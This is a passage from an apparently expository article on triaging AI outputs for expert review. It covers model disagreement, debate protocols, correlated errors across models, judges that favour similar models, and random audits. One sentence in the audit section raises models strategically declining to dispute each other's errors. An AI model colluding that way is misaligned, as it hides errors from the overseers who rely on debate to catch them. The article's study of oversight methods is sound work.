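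This separation was easier with the dice than it would be in practice, because the regression was given the quality of each die's description, which indicated how much information the judge had about that die. A working system would have to infer this, for example from how closely an item resembles those that experts have already labelled.

In the test on sentence pairs, the 100 annotators had labeled each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The method started with between zero and ten labels for each of the 3,113 pairs and selected 311 of them, a tenth, for more labels. Lail scored the estimates against labels withheld from the method. Error is the distance between the estimated and actual splits, from 0 to 2 for each pair, and the table gives the total reduction across the 311 selected pairs.

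| Pairs chosen for more labels | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items for expert review by their total uncertainty, the usual approach, did no better than chance. The judge's stated confidence was as unhelpful here as it was on the dice, averaging 90.3 out of 100 even though the judge's prediction errors were about three times as large as sampling noise alone would explain.

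The gain from ranking by ignorance is less certain than it appears from the 15.0 figure. The gain is about 0.05 per pair and comes from an exploratory comparison. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units. Its advantage over total uncertainty was 4.5 units, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 9.4.

Counting labels did about as well because the regression gave the judge's predictions almost equal weight on every pair, treating each as worth about five labels, so the ranking depended mostly on how many real labels each pair had. This seriously limits the method for triage, where a new output usually has no expert labels. If the judge is also equally reliable on every item, ranking by ignorance is almost no better than ranking by total uncertainty, and in Lail's simulation of that case the advantage was zero. The method could still help where the judge is much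 more reliable on some subjects than others, but no one has yet tested this on a real dataset.

### What it would take to settle an item

Some disagreements need more information instead of more experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether a chatbot's answer met a given standard. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of them. A subset of the cases had labels for the type of uncertainty, which a separate group of doctors had agreed on:

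| Uncertainty in the medical question | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Doctors may agree that the evidence is ambiguous and that a good answer should say so. But when the question leaves out the patient's age or medication, they have to guess, and their guesses differ. A triage system could ask the user for the missing facts before asking a doctor to review the answer. This would settle only some disputes, since the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

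Some of the remaining disagreement may come from doctors who contradict their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Lail's method counts this inconsistency as disagreement among experts.

Other disputes are easy for a person to settle because a crude tool caused them. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. In 87% of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. One bot removed a joke about body fat because the word "europoor" was on its list of racist terms.

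Llama 70B, the best of six models at predicting moderators' final decisions, did worse on cases that people had disputed among themselves (macro-F1 of 0.51) than on cases where people had overruled a bot (0.59). A system that flags both kinds of dispute in the same way would therefore mix hard judgements with quick corrections.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let the moderation model answer "yes", "no", that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the policy is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence sends the item to a senior reviewer, while an inconclusive policy prompts a policy update. The paper calls missing evidence aleatoric uncertainty and policy gaps epistemic uncertainty, so its terms don't match Lail's. A statistical model combines these answers with the moderation model's probabilities and stated confidence to predict errors.

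In a test on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of which were wrong, this system sent 148 decisions to people for review. Its F1 scores imply that it caught about 105 of the errors and that about 6% of the decisions it accepted were wrong. A simpler flag, based on the gap between the model's two most likely answers, sent 331 decisions to people and caught about 117 errors.

The reported costs are $38 for the new system, $132 for the simpler flag and $127 for no review. These figures exaggerate the benefit of review because the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Counting it once gives roughly $120 for the new system and $210 for the simpler flag. Review saves so little here because Bachar and colleagues set its cost at 64% of the cost of an error.

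When a rule is unclear, rewriting it can settle thousands of items at once. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, had a model check whether the written rules supported a moderation decision and whether they would also have supported the opposite one. They applied the check to 37,286 decisions from one large community, using three versions of its rules. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% of the decisions could have gone either way. Adding short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and the full text, with examples and exceptions, cut it to 7.4%. Compared with the titles alone, the full text resolved about 4,000 more decisions without anyone reviewing them individually.

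O'Herlihy and Català also tested triage that escalates whole communities. It automates moderation only in communities where the rules support at least 90% of decisions and no more than 15% could go either way. This would send about 21% of decisions to people and cut the share of automated decisions that the rules don't support from 5.66% to 2.72%. By those figures, the escalated communities contain about 62% of the unsupported decisions. The test used past decisions, and a model determined what the rules supported. In a check on 30 cases, the system's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.66.

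Disagreement between models can help identify rules that need revision. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave five OpenAI models requests that forced a choice between two values, then checked the answers against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Where the models disagreed most, all five failed the check on 9.7% of requests, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these failures came from rules that contradicted each other.

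Conflicts between rules may not fit Wawer and Chudziak's scheme. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares how two models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. The scheme would probably classify these as different justifications and prompt a search for more context, but the moderators need someone to decide which rule takes priority. People didn't agree much about these posts either (κ = 0.27).

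### Why contested items may still need a person

An expert label on a contested post may provide little information, but expert review can also help make the decision legitimate, which accuracy alone can't do. Whether to remove an offensive political comment is partly a decision about values, and the people affected may reasonably want a person to be responsible for it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation requires deliberation, appeals and an understanding of what a community values. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an arrangement in which models decide the easy cases and give human experts reasons to consider in the hard ones.

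On this view, ranking posts by the judge's ignorance would send the wrong ones to people, because a moderator would review post B while the machine handled post A, on which moderators are evenly split.

There is a good argument for human control over contested decisions, but it doesn't follow that a person must review every contested post. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, points out that frontline reviewers mostly aren't allowed to use discretion. They apply rules written to leave as little room for judgement as possible. The policy teams that can weigh values have time for only a tiny fraction of cases. Sending hundreds of contested posts to frontline reviewers would therefore cost a lot and add little of the judgement the argument calls for. A policy team could instead read a sample of similar posts, decide how the rule should apply to all of them, and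 hear appeals.

Where individual review is necessary, the number of reviewers should depend on how divided they are likely to be. If moderators split 80–20 on a post, a single reviewer gives the minority answer 20% of the time, and a majority of five does so about 6% of the time. If they split 50–50, either outcome is equally likely however many people vote. The operator therefore needs a policy for such posts, such as leaving them up unless the risk is high.

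Real disagreement between experts also complicates random audits. If two experts would disagree on a fifth of the accepted items, a single auditor will reject many labels that another would have approved, and the error rate among unflagged items will look too high. If two experts independently labeled each audited item, the operator could count the system's labels that both reject separately from those that only one rejects.

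## Errors that both models accept

Models often disagree on the same items that experts do, so many of those items are at least flagged for expert review. But when both models accept the same wrong answer, the item isn't flagged, because neither debater objects and the judge sees no argument for the right answer. Debate itself can cause this agreement, as it did among Shu's code judges, but two models can also make the same mistake before they see each other's answers.

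### Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 10% of them wrong, and an expert sees every question on which they differ. The share that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. With both rates at 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. Independent errors (ρ = 0) coincide on 1% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.56, they coincide on 6%.

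| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, accepted | 810 | 860 |
| Models differ, sent to an expert | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, accepted | 10 | 60 |
| Unflagged error rate | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Disagreement exposes 90 of each model's 100 errors when the errors are independent, but only 40 when they are correlated. The correlated pair therefore lets through six times as many errors. An operator who doesn't know the correct answers would probably still prefer that pair, because it sends experts fewer than half as many questions.

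On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match. Having more options helps less when two models often choose the same wrong one.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

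Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different developers. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on wrong answers 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, accuracy added 5.0 points and having the same developer added 6.6.

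*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a similarity score that is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

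All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A judge that resembles the debaters may therefore be confident about the errors they share.

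Newer models have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test of confident errors with each vendor's more expensive models, which still gave the same wrong answer as Jev 94.8% of the time. When they tried a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the cheaper language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

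A vote can't correct errors that both models accept. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so sending a lawyer every question with any dissent would catch at least about 90% of the majority's errors. However, with 15 models, at least one may also dissent on a large share of the questions that the majority gets right.

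### What nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives figures for both the errors caught and the reviews needed. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as "implies", "contradicts" or "neither", the same three labels used in Lail's experiment. The right answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

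The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Batra and colleagues' formula for the effective number of voters extends from three agents to any number *k*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The nine judges therefore provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number beyond about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%.

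The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement would have raised a flag. Sending all 681 pairs with any disagreement to people would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, a flag recall of 90%, but at an escalation rate of 68%.

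Ambiguity isn't the main explanation for these errors, although some are debatable because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 votes. In a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they amounted to 1.99 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, reducing the main figure from 2.18 to 1.94.

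Triage also depends on how often a whole group of models fails together, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine this rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of items, and any two of them are both wrong on 3%. All three could be wrong together on 3% of the items, or on none. A team should therefore count the items that every model gets wrong in a labelled sample.

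### Pairing each claim with its opposite

Counting shared errors normally requires correct labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether claims from five datasets were true. The models didn't debate or see one another's verdicts. For each pair of models, the researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept.

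Their method pairs each claim with its opposite, so exactly one of the two is true. For example, it pairs "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately.

| Both models' verdicts | Is there a shared error? | Can an observer without labels tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "smaller", reject "larger" | No | No, both models look consistent |
| Accept both | Yes | Yes, both models contradict themselves |
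| Accept "larger", reject "smaller" | Yes | No, both models look consistent |

Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs in the second row the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower than that. The third row is a shared flip, which looks just like agreement on the truth. If two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those also accept the true claim, the floor is 6% and false agreement is 10%.

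In their own yes-or-no answers, the typical pair of models accepted both claims 20.6% of the time on a dataset about whether one text implies another, 12.0% of the time for claims about film reviews, and 1.5% of the time for simple facts. Much of this came from a tendency to answer "yes". After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to remove that tendency, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

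Many errors remained hidden. On the three harder datasets, with the adjusted thresholds, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false.

A triage system could also use the same check to flag items for expert review. DREAM, for example, could ask each debater whether the passage supports the answer and, separately, whether it fails to support it, then send a person any item where both debaters answer yes to both questions. This would suit DREAM's Llama debaters, which lean toward "relevant". It would catch few errors from models that answer opposites consistently, because nearly all of their shared errors would be flips. The two claims also have to contradict each other, because accepting both is correct if both are true.

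### Detecting shared errors from activations

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the hidden errors by reading the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a claim is true. Replacing the models' answers with the probes' predictions cut average false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated with each other as the errors in the models' answers were. Disagreement between two probes still exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors on false claims.

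The researchers then trained a second classifier, the false-agreement detector, on both models' activations. It ranks only the claims that both probes accept, by how likely they are to be false. The table shows how often each method ranked a false claim above a true one, where 50% is chance. The columns show results for two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

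| Ranking method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 82% | 73% |
| Detector trained on the other four datasets | 64% | 66% |
| Smaller of the two probes' confidence margins | 71% | 77% |

The detector lost much of its accuracy on new data. Reviewing the top-ranked 10% of jointly accepted claims found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on the simple facts, but only 38% when it had trained on the other datasets instead. In 67 of 428 tests on unseen datasets with mass-mean probes, the detector ranked claims worse than chance. A team that moved a detector to a new task without checking it could therefore review the wrong items.

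The confidence margin measures how close the less confident probe was to changing its verdict. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. When experts reviewed the 10% of agreed claims with the smallest margins, 23.2% were false, compared with 10.2% in a random selection. For every 1,000 agreed claims, reviewing the 100 with the smallest margins would find about 23 errors, instead of about 10 with random selection, and leave about 79 errors undetected.

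A detector that read only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that read both models' activations, and probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better still, at 90%. A team with labels from its own task should therefore use them to train a more accurate judge of truth before building a detector for shared errors. Both approaches require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide.

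### Using models from different families

The most common remedy is to pair models from different developers. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with mass-mean probes, this reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for two models shows why the gain is so small. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the more independent partner is wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%, that chance rises to 5.1%. This happened in practice on the simple facts, where the pair with the least correlated errors had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. DREAM's mixed pair of Llama and Qwen was also less accurate than two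 copies of Llama.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a correlation of 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Teams should choose a pair by measuring shared errors on their own kind of item, and include pairs from the same family in the comparison.

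### Evidence from outside the models

When two models agree because they share a misconception, checking their answer against a test suite or a database of court rulings can reveal the error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, because consensus doesn't provide it.

Outside evidence can still show something slightly different from what needs to be checked. In the CyberGym benchmark, an AI agent must write an input that triggers a known security flaw. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed version. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined 1,286 passing inputs from one model, GLM-5.3, and judged that 89 (6.9%) had triggered a different flaw. In one case, the target was a flaw in how a program read one kind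 of font table, but the input crashed another part of the program. It passed because the fixed version also repaired that part.

A language model made many of these judgments, and nobody has independently validated them, so the 6.9% figure is provisional. The font example still shows that a wrong answer can pass the test, so some passing items need to be checked at random.

### What a random audit can establish

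A random audit of the accepted items measures the rate of unflagged errors, whatever their cause. Models could strategically avoid disputing each other's errors, but an audit would still count those errors because it doesn't depend on the models' honesty.

Suppose experts check 300 accepted items and find no errors. If 1% of all accepted items were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time:

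$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the unflagged error rate is below about 1%. When a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 3% for 100 items and 0.3% for 1,000. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the batch, so an audit adds a larger share of expert time to a small batch than to a large one. In the opening example, experts spent 75 hours on 150 flagged outputs out of 1,000. Auditing 300 accepted outputs would take another 150 hours. With 100,000 outputs and the same escalation rate, experts would spend 7,500 hours on flagged outputs, and the same audit would add only 2%.

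Ding and Wu give a real example of triage followed by an audit. They wanted to know whether the description, code changes and reference crash in each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks concerned the same flaw. Two runs of one model each labelled every task and agreed on 1,400. Experts decided the other 107, including four where neither run had been right. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels then checked 90 of the agreed tasks.

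| Label that both runs gave | Tasks | Audited | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| A flaw matching the description remains in the fixed version | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Other inconsistencies | 117 | 25 | 0 |

Two errors in 90 would suggest an error rate of 2.2%. But the audit deliberately covered more of the smaller groups, and both errors came from a group with only 149 tasks. Weighting each group by its size gives

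$$\frac{149}{1{,}400} \times \frac{2}{25} \approx 0.85\%$$

or about 12 wrong labels. The larger uncertainty is in the first row, where an undetected inconsistency would be. Finding no errors in 40 tasks only limits the error rate there to 7.5%, which could mean as many as 85 bad tasks that both runs passed. Checking 300 tasks from that row would have lowered the limit to 1%.

A triage team also needs an audit to report how often reviewers reject the label that the models agreed on. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about audio, had two people independently review a random 200 of the items on which two models agreed. It reports that the reviewers agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often they rejected the models' label, since two people can agree with each other that the models are wrong.

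### Correcting an overall score

Triage can also distort a benchmark score, because flagged outputs are more likely to be wrong. In the opening example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, so the model's true accuracy is 90%. The experts review the 150 flagged outputs and find 60 errors. Scoring only the reviewed outputs gives an accuracy of 60%, while counting every unreviewed output as correct gives 94%.

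A random audit corrects both figures. Suppose the experts also check a random 200 of the 850 accepted outputs and find nine errors. Each flagged output stands only for itself, while each audited output stands for 850/200 = 4.25 outputs, so the estimated total is

$$60 + 9 \times 4.25 \approx 98 \text{ errors}$$

and the estimated accuracy is 90.2%. The weights are essential. Simply pooling all 350 reviewed outputs would give 80.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same correction for a moderation system that samples risky posts more often, in which each post's weight is one divided by its chance of selection.

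Flag recall is subject to the same bias, which doctors call verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it can make a test seem to miss fewer cases than it does. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan caught only 57% of all cancers.

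That correction depends heavily on the five missed cancers. If the biopsies had found two, the estimate would have been 77%, and if they had found eight, it would have been 45%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows a similar problem in a simulation of AI-labelled data. Misses caused 12% of the distortion in the results, but the estimate from an audit of 400 records, which found four missed cases, was 45%. An audit of 1,500 records found 16 missed cases and gave an estimate of 21%. A team therefore needs a larger audit to estimate flag recall than to estimate overall accuracy.

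Model confidence can make an audit slightly more efficient, even if it is poorly calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by stated confidence, sampled at random within each group and weighted the groups by size. The true accuracy was 80.54%. Over 5,000 simulated audits of 200 answers each, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sampling equally from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 points because it used too many labels on small groups.

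Choi and colleagues calculated that letting another model do the audit, and using human labels only to estimate that model's error rates, would reduce the number of human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on one benchmark and for none on the other. They assumed that model verdicts were free and unlimited. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting for its mistakes would take about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of the answers directly.

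## Reducing the time an expert spends on each disputed item

A flag determines how many items an expert reviews, but the total effort also depends on how long each review takes:

$$\text{expert hours} = N \cdot q \cdot t$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *q* the escalation rate and *t* the hours per flagged output. In the opening example, each review took half an hour and the total was 75 hours. Cutting each review to ten minutes would save 50 hours, with no more outputs accepted without review. Debate might make this possible because it identifies the points of disagreement before the expert starts reviewing.

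### From a long output to one claim

Suppose a model writes a 12-page report concluding that a $1.8 million warehouse will pay for itself in six years, and a second model estimates nine. When the models compare calculations, their building costs match, but the first counts savings of $300,000 a year and the second $200,000. The difference is the rent on the old building, which the company stops paying only if it can end the lease early. An expert can check one clause of the lease instead of all 12 pages of the report.

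A narrowed question is better for rejecting outputs than for approving them. If the clause contradicts the report, the expert can reject the report at once. But if the clause supports the report, there could still be an error elsewhere, such as a wrong building cost that both models accepted.

The opening example had 150 flagged outputs, 60 of them wrong. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to check the disputed point in each output and 20 minutes to check the rest, and that 48 of the 60 errors are at the disputed point.

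| What the expert reads | Expert hours | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output | 75 | 60 |
| The disputed point only | 25 | 48 |
| The disputed point, then the rest if the point holds up | 59 | 60 |

When the disputed point holds up, reading the rest of the output takes 34 more hours in total than stopping there. It finds the last 12 errors, at just under three hours each. Finding an error among the unflagged outputs took more than ten hours, so a team should finish reading its flagged outputs before it searches the unflagged ones.

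### Models that look for the source of their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented at ICML, 2026) tests a procedure designed to find this kind of point, which the paper calls the crux. Two models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning and lists every conflict with its own, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it compares the evidence and decides which side has the stronger argument. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The process repeats until the models agree or have completed five rounds, and a weaker model judges the result.

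One example asks for a step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. GPT-4o chose 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7. In a standard debate, Claude gave a full solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. A judge who couldn't solve the puzzle could still check whether each equation used all four numbers.

The main test used 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, three sets of expert-level questions. On each question, two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges. In the standard debates, each debater had to defend its first answer for all five rounds.

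| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accept the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Standard debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but not as well as always trusting Claude in one pair and Kimi in the other. A team could learn which model to trust in each pair from a small labelled sample.

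The improvement is also weak evidence about narrowing, because the judge rarely saw a dispute. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer on 605 of those. The published accuracies imply that about 229 final answers were wrong. Even if the final answers to all 12 remaining disputes were wrong, more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong too. Sending experts only those 12 disputes would have caught at most about 5% of the errors.

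The list of conflicts is the useful part of the procedure for triage. A system that flags items by the models' first answers could also give the expert the conflicts the models listed in the first round, even if they later agreed. Jiang and colleagues did not test this. All of their judges were non-expert models, so the study did not measure expert time, and its accuracy gains may not carry over to experts. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, which they also tested with GPT-4 as a judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge on each set of questions, but debate was about three points better with the two stronger judges.

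### Twenty bits out of a million

A mathematical result suggests that a judge might need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The debate can be any length.

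Their proof uses cross-examination. Suppose that answering the question takes a computation of *s* simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values.

1. Alice, one of the debaters, writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob, her opponent, names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes about log₂ *s* bits, then reads Alice's result and the two values that went into it. That is three more bits.
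4. If the result doesn't follow from the two values, Bob wins.

The judge therefore needs at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. There is also a minimum. If the answer can depend on any of the input's *n* bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. For a million-bit input, this is

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$$

The general theorem covers PSPACE/poly, which is roughly every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an impractically long time. These are exactly the problems for which the number of bits needed grows no faster than a constant multiple of log *n*. Because that constant can be larger than one, 20 bits is a minimum, and some questions need more. If a million-bit question takes a trillion steps to compute, cross-examination needs about 43 bits.

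The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest one plays perfectly, so if Alice makes a mistake, Bob always finds it. Real models miss errors, and if Bob overlooks the wrong step, the judge accepts a wrong answer after reading very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models among the open problems.

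Even with perfect debaters, the number of bits the judge needs wouldn't predict how many minutes an expert needs. Forty-three bits, or about five letters of ordinary text, are enough for the judge in the theorem because everyone knows in advance what each bit means and how to check each step. In a medical report, one step might be the claim that a shadow on a scan is scar tissue. Checking that claim could take a radiologist as long as reading the whole scan, and the radiologist would also have to understand an argument that may be unclear or misleading. Still, the theorem is a reason to expect that the part an expert must check can grow much more slowly than the output.

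### Faster reviews and missed errors

Tests with people show that directing a reviewer's attention can save time but reduce accuracy. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with up to two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the answers with key facts highlighted, and others saw them without highlights.

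| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72% | 55% |
| Wrong answers caught per hour | about 21 | about 21 |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that the highlights did not help students find errors faster. Students with highlights checked more answers per hour but missed more of the errors in them.

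By these figures, highlights improve a reviewer's overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. That may be true of model answers in general, but it often won't be true of flagged ones. In the opening example, 40% of the flagged answers were wrong.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with 80 crowd workers who checked factual claims. Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim when they read a ChatGPT explanation and 2.53 minutes when they read Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those who had no help.

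Other workers read one ChatGPT argument for each side, much like a single-round debate. This reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than the workers who read the passages. Some of the arguments were poor, including one that tried to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14. Stronger advocates are harder to dismiss, and in Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions, people who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

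Errors outside the disputed point may be the hardest to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models detect flaws in a chain of reasoning, and both had the most trouble with missing steps. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or an invented fact is on the page. An expert who sees only the disputed sentence is even less likely to notice that the report never considered a patient's other medication.

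### Do reviewers need the whole debate?

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of this question in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They gave 194 crowd workers questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had two possible answers, and workers had 90 seconds to choose one. Every worker could open the story. Depending on the condition, they also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, or those quotations and a written argument for each answer. The workers rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question twice. The accuracy figures cover about half of the questions.

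| What workers saw | Median time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 69 seconds | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 54 seconds | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% |

The quotations saved 15 seconds and seem to have improved accuracy, while the arguments added nothing measurable. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments. The two sides had written without seeing each other's case, so the researchers then added a round of counter-arguments, but this didn't help either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

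This supports showing reviewers the evidence for a disputed point before any arguments about it. But the workers weren't experts, people rather than AI models wrote the arguments, and the 90-second limit may have hidden larger differences in how long the workers took.

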